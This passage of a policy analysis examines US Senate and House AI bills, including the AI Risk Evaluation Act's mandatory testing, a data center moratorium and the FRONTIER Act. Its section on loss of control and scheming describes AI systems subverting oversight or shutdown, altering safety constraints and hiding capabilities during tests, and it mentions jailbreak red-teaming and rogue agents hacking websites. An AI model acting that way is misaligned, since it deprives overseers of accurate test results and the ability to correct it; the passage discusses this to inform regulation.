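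No senator appears to have reintroduced the bill, although its four cosponsors all stayed in the Senate. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), which announced Reed's military AI bill in June 2026, mentions the April 2024 framework but not the bill that came from it. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported in February that Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, were reintroducing the Future of AI Innovation Act, a milder proposal from the same Congress as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Under it, CAISI would develop voluntary standards with industry.

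The power to refuse a model returned to Senate talks in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. The narrow list of dangers also seems to have lasted. Ted Cruz described the bill he was working on with Republican leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as one about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

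## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025, nine months after the Romney bill expired in committee. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program for frontier models and would require developers to take part. The tests would cover loss of control, which the Romney bill left out. But the department could not reject a model, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if it did badly in the tests.

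### Who would have to take part

The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which goes through the same steps as a bill. Most agency rules, by contrast, take effect unless Congress votes them down. This requirement prevents the Secretary from extending the bill to smaller projects without Congress, but it also makes the threshold slow to adjust. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* raises the same worry about improving algorithms that MIRI had about the 2024 threshold. The Secretary's new definition could be based on what systems can do instead of on compute, and by then the department would have test results to draw on.

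A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill does not exempt small companies. A start-up that downloaded a very large open-weight model and substantially retrained it would have the same duties as the company that built it, even if the start-up did not have the original training data.

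Deployment means releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to the system outside the developer's custody, so a trial with a few outside customers would count but internal use would not. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The bill does not require automatic disclosure at those stages, but the department might still be able to request materials, because the definition of a developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run". Every covered developer must hand over materials on request, whether or not it has deployed anything.

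That power would be hard to use, because developers would not have to tell the department when they start training. A company could also argue that an unfinished model has not yet crossed the threshold, or that a model it keeps for its own staff is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

### A test with no pass mark

Section 4 requires developers to "participate in the program" and to give the Secretary, on request, the materials the program needs. These may include the system's code, training data, weights (the parameters), and details of its design and training. Nobody may deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. The fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, whereas the Romney bill set $1 million a day as its maximum.

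Under the program in Section 5, the department would offer standardized and classified tests, using red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers. The red teams would try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, using jailbreaks at least as strong as those expected in real use. The department would also arrange independent assessments where feasible. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks, and the department would develop recommendations for containing and reducing them.

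Neither section sets a standard that a model must meet, lets the Secretary forbid deployment because of a test result, or requires a developer to follow the recommendations. If the tests showed that a model gave reliable help with making a nerve agent, a developer that had cooperated fully could still publish the weights the day after receiving the report. A developer that refused to hand over its training data could not lawfully release even a harmless model.

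S. 2938 mandates evaluation of advanced AI systems, but it is not a licensing law because it sets no safety criteria for release and has no approval step. Several early accounts described a stronger bill. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that no model could go to consumers until it met "required safety criteria", and that the fines were for operating without "government clearance". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) wrote of "testing and approval before deployment", and Biometric Update wrote of "pre-market approvals". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the first report on the bill, was more accurate. It said developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. MIRI likewise calls the bill "disclosure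 before deployment".

Reading the bill as an approval requirement has some basis, because the bill never defines "participate". If the word means handing over the model and answering questions, a developer could comply within days. If it means completing the tests, the department could hold a model back by not finishing them, since the bill sets no deadline and no route of appeal. The Secretary could also keep asking for more material. Reason reported that Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The bill gives the department no formal veto, but the risk of delay is real. Defining participation and setting a time limit, such as the Romney bill's 90 days, would remove most of that risk.

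The department would have 90 days to set up the program, but the ban on deployment has no delayed start, so read literally, it would apply before there was a program to join. The bill also does not exempt models already on the market. Courts would probably not fine a company for failing to join a program that did not exist, but Congress could easily prevent the problem by delaying the ban.

The bill would make testing compulsory but attach no consequence to failing the test. Its stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later regulation. That is a reasonable answer to one of the main objections to the 2023 licensing framework, the lack of an agreed safety test, because a few years of compulsory testing might produce one. In the meantime, though, the department could find that a model was dangerous and have only persuasion to stop its release. A narrow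 power to suspend a model after an alarming result would have closed that gap without making every release wait for approval.

### Loss of control and scheming

The tests would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers loss of control, scheming, the risk that foreign adversaries or terrorists turn a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and significant harm to civil liberties, competition and labor markets, as well as attempts at any of these.

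The bill lists seven kinds of loss of control. In six of them, an AI system:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming;
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set;
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorization;
- operates beyond its intended scope;
- pursues goals other than the intended ones;
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms.

The seventh, any other unpredictable behavior that is harmful to humanity, is the only one that requires harm. A chatbot that writes 150 words when its operator asked for 100 has technically acted contrary to its instructions, and so has an agent that switches off its own monitoring software. No fine in S. 2938 depends on the definition, so this breadth matters less than it would in a law that punished incidents. But Congress would learn very little from a count of incidents unless the department also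 graded them by severity.

Scheming is behavior by an AI system that deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. It overlaps with loss of control but deserves separate testing because it can make other tests unreliable. A model that recognizes a test might hide a dangerous ability until after its release, leading testers to report a low risk. This is one reason to give testers the model's weights, which would let them retrain the model to see whether a hidden ability appears, or study its internal workings. They can do neither if they can only send it questions.

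The economic part of the definition is much harder to test. A laboratory can measure which tasks a model performs as well as a paralegal, but not how many paralegals law firms will dismiss. The definition also refers to an erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", so on a strict reading an incident would have to damage all three. The "and" is probably a drafting error, since the bill lists the three separately elsewhere.

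The bill defines incidents but does not require developers to report them. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, has argued that testing before deployment is "not enough" and that Congress should combine it with reports of harm that occurs afterwards. The department would update its findings for Congress every year, but it would rely on its own requests, the press and voluntary disclosures by companies to learn of accidents.

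### Licensing, nationalization and the seven-year limit

The Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it at least once a year. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the program would be due by 30 May and the plan by 24 February 2028. If the department used all of its time to set up the program, it would have 270 days for testing before the plan was due.

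The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and oversight structures based on the test results. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 licensing proposal could therefore return as an Energy Department recommendation. The plan would also outline automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, propose ways to keep the rules current as algorithms improve, and suggest any new agency or funding that permanent oversight might need. Congress would have to pass another law to put any of this into effect.

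Coyle (2025), in *Review*, accepts that the bill gives the department no power to regulate AI, but calls the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation, partly because nothing in it prohibits the department from regulating. That last argument is weak, because an agency can regulate only if Congress authorizes it to. The prediction is still plausible, because the department would have to give Congress a regulatory plan every year, and the licensing requirements would already be drafted if a serious accident created the political will to adopt them.

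The most contentious instruction concerns artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines partly by the ability to match or exceed human performance across most domains. If it "seems likely to arise", the program must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". Reason called this ominous, while MIRI welcomed it as a sign that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. Congress would have to separately authorize any takeover of a company, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners. The clause could still make testing harder. Developers would have a reason to share as little of their weights and code as the law allows, because the department receiving them would also be under orders to study whether the government should own them.

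The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, but the duty to participate and the ban on deployment have no end date. If the program ended, developers would still be legally required to join it. The sponsors presumably did not intend this, and adding one sentence to the bill would fix it.

### Could the Energy Department do the work?

The Department of Energy is a sensible place to test models for weapons risks. It runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and its national laboratories design nuclear weapons and handle classified research, so their staff can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon would work. In 2024, two other senators, Joe Manchin, a West Virginia independent, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, proposed a bill that included an AI risk evaluation program at the department, according to ExecutiveGov. The Senate Energy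 Committee approved the bill that November, according to AIP's *Department of Energy AI Act*, but it did not become law.

S. 2938 provides no new funding, unlike the Romney bill and the Obernolte–Trahan draft. The department would have to take money and staff from other work, or wait for Congress to fund the program in a separate spending law. The Secretary could recommend more funding in the 360-day plan, but that plan would come nine months after the program was due. The bill also lacks special hiring authority like the Romney bill's. This matters less because contractors run most of the national laboratories and have more freedom over pay.

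Ninety days would be a tight deadline for setting up the program, even with a budget. The department would need tests, secure computers and staff who could attack a frontier model as skillfully as an expert hacker would. Companies update their models often, and the bill does not specify whether a developer must submit each new version. Without funding, the program would probably start with a developer questionnaire and a few tests borrowed from elsewhere. CAISI already runs tests of this kind, but the bill does not mention it, so companies could face duplicate testing by two federal bodies.

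The bill also raises a security problem. If the department collected the weights of every covered model, it would hold several companies' most valuable files in one place, and the bill sets no standard for protecting them. Coyle objects that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing the information or releasing it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The concern about public release is somewhat overstated, since FOIA already exempts trade secrets and properly classified information. The risk of theft is harder to dismiss, but the department could reduce it by testing models on the developers' own computers. The bill allows this because it lets the Secretary decide what to request.

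### Reasons, support and opposition

*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), an announcement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, gives both sponsors' reasons for the bill. Hawley said that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", and that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market without basic testing. He also promised that the program would give the public the information it needed to benefit from AI and avoid its pitfalls, but the bill does not guarantee this. The reports would go to the developers and the plans to Congress, much of the testing would be classified, and nobody would have to publish a public version.

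By September 2026 the senators were relying more on recent accidents in their arguments. In a letter asking congressional leaders for a vote, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites and systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Hawley was milder in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying that the administration was already doing some of this testing "informally" and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it and firm it up".

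The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the White House's unpublished testing framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. S. 2938 would base testing on a public law that a new president could not simply revoke, although the tests themselves could stay secret.

The accidents also showed that the bill is weak on internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Blumenthal urged senators to support S. 2938, and Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The sponsors could address much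 of the concern about internal use by requiring developers to notify the department before they start training or using a covered model.

Safety groups welcomed the bill. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a serious attempt at creating transparency, accountability, and guardrails" in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. MIRI wrote that "overall, it looks great to me". It valued the bill partly as a precedent for imposing costs on AI development when necessary, which is what opponents feared. MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to explain how the United States could be sure nobody abroad was building superintelligence unsafely, since testing American models would not reveal that.

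None of the leading developers appears to have taken a public position on S. 2938. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and plans for reducing risk before release, but Biometric Update notes that these remarks were not an endorsement of the bill. S. 2938 would go much further by requiring companies to hand over the model. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the September 2026 hearing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to working on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not mention S. 2938.

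Critics outside the companies were more direct. Reason argued that compliance would take time and money that could help keep American AI ahead. Republican senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott likewise stressed competition with China at the hearing. How much the bill would slow companies depends largely on what "participate" means. Handing over existing files would take a developer little effort, but waiting months for an underfunded department to finish its tests could make it lose its lead over a rival.

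The bill also conflicted with the administration's policy. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasts it with President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which put innovation and removing barriers ahead of new safeguards. The two sides had some common ground on testing, but disagreed more about whether the government should require it. MeriTalk noted that standardized assessments of AI systems were a priority for Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director.

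### The committee record and the Blackburn draft

The Senate referred S. 2938 to Cruz's Commerce Committee in September 2025. Blumenthal was its only cosponsor until March 2026, when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, joined him. *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) said that Blackburn, as a subcommittee chair, might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition was likely. As of June, no further action had been recorded, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and Blackburn was the only one of the committee's 28 members who had signed on.

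The senators' September letter did not lead to a vote. Cruz was instead working with Thune and Klobuchar on his own bill. President Trump, whose signature S. 2938 would need, had just written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. The bill will expire with this Congress.

Blackburn also put the testing program into a much larger bill, which MeriTalk calls the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The name is an acronym of the draft's formal title, which begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. The 2026 draft is divided into 17 titles, covering subjects including children's online safety, copyright, the repeal of Section 230 and the preemption of state laws.

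Title VI of the draft repeats S. 2938 almost word for word. It has the same threshold, duties, minimum fine and instruction on nationalization, and the same time limits of 90 days, 360 days and seven years. It omits the opening statement of purpose and takes its definition of AI from an existing law. It shares the main gaps in S. 2938 because it leaves "participate" undefined and adds no funding for the program.

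Title VII of the draft would let people sue AI developers over defective products. A product that broke an applicable safety law would count as defective with respect to the risks that law was meant to reduce. If a court treated Title VI as such a law, a developer that skipped the department's tests could lose lawsuits as well as pay fines. Taking the tests would not protect the developer from liability, because a court could still find a product defective even if it complied with every safety law. Title IX would separately give CAISI a role in voluntary standards and testing.

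Blackburn does not appear to have introduced the draft, since the published text still has blanks for the bill number and committee. No committee could therefore mark it up, and S. 2938 remained the only formal version of the program before the Senate.

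## The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act of 2026

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214. The bill would halt work on AI data centers, the large buildings full of chips where companies train and run their models, until Congress regulates AI. It is meant to stop companies from adding computing power, which the testing bills would allow. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first bill of its kind.

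Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the bill with Sanders and introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on 24 June, three months after the Senate version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has the same operative provisions as the Senate bill. The Senate referred its version to the Commerce Committee, while the House referred its version to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

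### Which sites the halt would cover

The bill treats all buildings and equipment on connected land under common control as one data center, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by dividing a campus among its subsidiaries. The moratorium covers any data center "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It also covers any data center that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling.

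Twenty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a 20-megawatt site could run about 14,000. At the speed assumed earlier for a training run, those chips would take about seven months to perform 10^26 operations. The rack limit separates AI hardware from most ordinary computing, since two eight-H100 servers together draw about 20 kilowatts.

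These limits would cover large sites without requiring proof of what the owner uses them for. They would therefore include some sites that have little to do with AI, such as a large Bitcoin mine that cools its machines by submerging them in liquid. A smaller site is still covered if it runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The bill has no exemption for universities, hospitals or the government, so it could stop the Energy Department from upgrading its largest supercomputers.

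From the day of enactment, neither construction nor upgrading could "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The bill does not define upgrading. Ocasio-Cortez's office describes the bill as a halt on new data centers and the "expansion" of existing ones, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill's text appears to go further, because its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks. Replacing old chips with faster ones in the same building would probably count as an upgrade. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one probably would not, but identical chips might no longer be on sale after a few years.

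### Who would enforce it

The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fines or prison terms, whereas the Romney bill and S. 2938 both include fines of $1 million a day. The power over permits is also limited, because local governments issue most of the permits a data center needs.

The Justice Department could probably ask a court to stop an illegal project, and few banks would finance one, which might deter a company from building a new data center. A company that quietly installed faster chips in an existing one would be much harder to catch and would risk little.

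The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its finances, water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs. Each report would have to include a certification that the center has used no federal, state or local subsidies. Many states give data centers tax breaks, so that certification would be false for many existing centers.

### What would end the halt

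The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity";
- workers benefit from the economic gains of AI and robotics, including through policies to prevent AI from displacing jobs and to share AI companies' wealth with the public;
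- data centers built or upgraded afterwards do not raise consumers' utility bills;
- they do not worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- the communities they affect can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidies;
- they create union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

The first condition is a licensing requirement much broader than the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023, since "artificial intelligence products" could include a photo-editing app. But it would require approval only before release, so a developer could still use an unapproved model internally. Some of the other conditions are impossible to meet if read literally. For example, no law can ensure that a data center does not worsen climate change while its power comes partly from gas.

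The list would not really bind Congress, because a later Congress could repeal the halt with none of the conditions met. It is better understood as an opening demand, and its force would come from changing what happens when Congress does nothing. Construction now continues while Congress is deadlocked, but under S. 4214 it would stay stopped, and the companies that now benefit from delay would need Congress to act.

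The temporary halt could last for years because ending it would take a new law, which a Senate minority could block or a president could veto. Congress has failed to pass AI bills much simpler than the one the Act's conditions describe.

### The export rule

A halt in one country gives companies a reason to build in another. Section 4 tries to prevent this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. The ban covers hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI models at scale outside such centers, including chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage. It also covers reexports, in which a buyer ships the hardware from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country.

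Export controls usually single out adversaries, but this rule would apply to Britain and Japan as much as to China. Probably no country has laws that cover the whole list, and the United States would not have them at enactment either. Unless the Secretary read "comparable" very loosely, the rule would begin as a nearly worldwide ban on selling American hardware for large-scale AI. American chipmakers would then lose most of their AI sales at once, because the moratorium would also keep domestic customers from building data centers.

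The ban would continue after the halt at home ended, because Section 4 has no end date. It might then become a real incentive, because a country that wanted American chips could copy the laws Congress had passed. Until then, the standard would be a list of aims that each government could interpret differently.

### How far a construction halt would slow AI

Construction is easier to police than training because building sites are visible and large data centers need power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to hide. The lack of an agreed safety test was a problem for the licensing proposals, but a construction halt doesn't require one, since officials would need to know only whether someone was building.

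Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The bill would stop only part of this spending, because the total is worldwide and includes things other than data centers, such as Amazon's warehouses. Still, after a complete two-year halt, a developer that had planned to double its hardware every year would have a quarter of what it expected.

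But existing data centers would keep running, and they can already train powerful models. A one-gigawatt site, 50 times the bill's limit, could hold about 700,000 H100s and perform 10^26 operations in roughly four days. S. 4214 would therefore not prevent developers from training any models of the size that S. 2938 covers. Developers would have to divide a fixed supply of chips between training, experiments and paying customers, but a developer that cared most about staying ahead could give training a larger share.

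Even with a fixed supply of chips, AI systems would become more capable because algorithms would keep improving. The moratorium would probably also slow that improvement somewhat, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. Overall, AI progress would likely slow, especially in the work that needs the most chips.

The companies that already own the most data centers would gain an advantage over their rivals. Start-ups and universities mostly rent their computing power, and rents would rise as demand grew and supply did not. The complaint about entrenching the largest firms applies more strongly to the moratorium than to licensing, because a newcomer could not build its own data center at any price.

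The export rule would make it harder to build data centers abroad, but it has gaps. It would not affect American chips already installed in other countries, and the bill does not forbid American companies from renting them. Foreign companies could also buy chips that are outside American jurisdiction. China makes its own AI chips, so the rule could slow Chinese developers without stopping them. How much the halt slowed AI development worldwide would depend on how quickly other chipmakers could replace American supply, which the bill would give them a strong incentive to do.

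### Four reasons for one halt

The bill's findings are mostly warnings about AI itself. They cite AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", as well as the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

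A data center moratorium would only partly guard against catastrophic AI, because a single training run in an existing data center could still produce a catastrophic model. The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down, but Hassabis would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Amodei favored trying to slow down if other countries did. S. 4214 would start the US moratorium without waiting for other countries or companies, and its export rule is its only attempt to get other countries to slow down.

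A halt would do more to limit job losses. The bill's findings quote Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and a similar one from Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley. These are forecasts, and Amodei runs a company that sells the technology. But if they are right, companies would have to run models on an enormous scale every working day to replace millions of workers, and a shortage of data centers would slow that. The delay would allow time for retraining or new labor laws, though the bill provides neither.

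Electricity bills are a more immediate grievance, and Ocasio-Cortez said that data center construction had inflated them in communities across the country. When a utility builds a substation or power line for a data center, it may recover the cost from all its customers. A large new buyer can also push up the price of power when supply is short. Stopping construction would prevent both effects at new sites, but it would not lower the charges that customers already pay for existing ones.

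The remaining complaint is about data centers' local effects. Representative Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, said that data centers were "dirtying our air and water" as well as straining the grid, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). A moratorium would directly protect towns that don't want a data center. But it would also stop projects that towns want for the tax revenue, even though the bill's own condition on local consent suggests that communities should be able to choose.

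Ocasio-Cortez added two abuses to the list: sexually explicit deepfakes and government surveillance aided by AI companies. Existing data centers have ample capacity for both, so any remedy would have to come from the later laws.

### Bills that make data centers pay for their power

Other members of Congress have tried to address electricity costs while letting construction continue. The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340), by Representatives Gabe Evans (R-Colorado) and Kathy Castor (D-Florida), would require states to consider a standard making data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. States would have a year to begin considering it and two years to finish, but they could reject it. The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on 16 September 2026, as Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) reported. Rashida Tlaib, an original cosponsor of the moratorium,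 was one of the three who voted no.

Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said the House ratepayer protection bill would "largely reinforce" a shift already under way as more states adopt special rates for very large customers, according to Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, introduced a mandatory alternative that would make AI companies and other very large customers finance the grid infrastructure they need in return for reliable transmission service.

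Senate Democrats blocked the House bill twice in September. The second vote was 57 to 43, three short of the 60 needed to proceed. The Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless", and the Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying his party a win before the election, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026).

Even Heinrich's version would address only one of the four complaints behind the moratorium. A company that paid for every power line could still train any model it liked, replace workers with it and build where the neighbors objected. For the largest developers, a grid connection costs little compared with the chips, so these bills would hardly slow AI. That is also why the bills attract votes from members who want the data centers built. Evans, for example, told the House that the United States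 needed data centers to compete with China.

### Support, opposition and the bill's record

The moratorium had little support in Congress at first. Sanders introduced S. 4214 without a cosponsor. In PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez's House bill had nine cosponsors in June, all Democrats.

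On the day she introduced the House bill, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium at a markup of milder energy bills (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). He did not cosponsor H.R. 9442 at its introduction. A month later he said he would first seek federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and keep a moratorium as a threat if Congress could not agree on them (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Half a dozen towns in his district had recently imposed their own moratoriums or rejected large projects.

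Democratic leaders did not endorse the moratorium. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, said it was "not a position that I've articulated at this moment", according to Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026). Castor objected that Congress could not simply "stop everything now". Schumer told union leaders in July that his caucus wanted data centers to pay their fair share, but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" His audience is significant because the bill divides labor's interests. It promises union jobs at future sites, but construction workers at current sites would lose their jobs on the day it took effect.

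The Republicans who control the committees opposed a pause more firmly. In November, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs Energy and Commerce, still opposed any pause, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. The Trump administration has pushed for more data centers. The industry has resisted burdens much smaller than a halt. Davidson (2026) reported in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that data center companies objected to late changes in that bill after the Energy and Commerce Committee unanimously approved it. Meanwhile, Pallone's staff had been questioning Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and other companies about their energy use and dealings with local communities.

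The public has turned against AI data centers faster than Congress has. In a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey of 1,000 people in late August, 65 percent said they would oppose an AI data center in their community, including 52 percent of Republicans. People can oppose a data center nearby without wanting a national halt, but local opposition explains why the issue spread. In July, New York became the first state to pause permits for new data centers.

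On 17 November, after the midterm elections, Pingree and Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, joined two newly elected members outside the Capitol to renew demands for the bill's passage. The environmental group Food & Water Watch hosted the event. Pingree spoke about energy prices and pollution, which suggests that support for the moratorium is growing more because of those complaints than because of the warnings about human extinction in the bill's findings.

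Neither version has come close to becoming law, and both will expire when this Congress ends. Sanders has since made the safety argument more directly in a September bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

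## The FRONTIER Act: disclosure, audits and licensed verifiers

A month after Ocasio-Cortez introduced the data center moratorium in the House, three Republican and three Democratic representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which relies on disclosure and inspection instead. Developers of the most advanced models would have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a body with a federal licence, to judge whether they manage those risks well enough.

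Jay Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan and four other cosponsors: Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The idea of licensed private verifiers is older than the bill. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation traces it to an April 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield, who studies law. Under their plan, officials would set the safety goal, and private regulators with a licence would compete over how to reach it. Fathom, a nonprofit that has turned the idea into model legislation, praised the FRONTIER Act for not fixing one testing method in law.

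### From the discussion draft to the bill

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also had titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and it incorporated a dozen existing bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One section would have made employers disclose AI's role in mass layoffs, and others would have paid for scholarships and teacher training. Within seven weeks, the sponsors dropped nearly all of this and rewrote the part on frontier models.

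The draft had two tiers of developer, and *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that even the lower tier covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no products would therefore have had no duties. The bill has no revenue floor in its lowest tier. The draft also required every developer with over $500 million in revenue to hire an IVO, while the bill requires this only of a few much larger companies and sets a simpler audit for the next tier down.

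The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, as New York does, instead of the draft's 15 days, which matched California's deadline. It also adds a federal register of developers and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a dangerous model by emergency order. Its preemption of state laws is narrower than the draft's but no longer expires after three years.

The bill drops some useful provisions from the draft. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft describes a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, with reinstatement and double back pay for those who lost their jobs. The bill has no such ban. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, calls the omission odd because the bill creates a confidential channel for any member of the public, including an employee, to report an incident. The draft's $100 million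 a year for CAISI is also gone, and the bill does not mention CAISI.

### Three tiers of developer

The tiers are cumulative, so a company in the top one has the duties of all three.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
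| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuing assessment by an IVO |

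The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the compute threshold as 10 × 26, or 260, operations. A second *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office confirms that the sponsors mean 10^26. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier.

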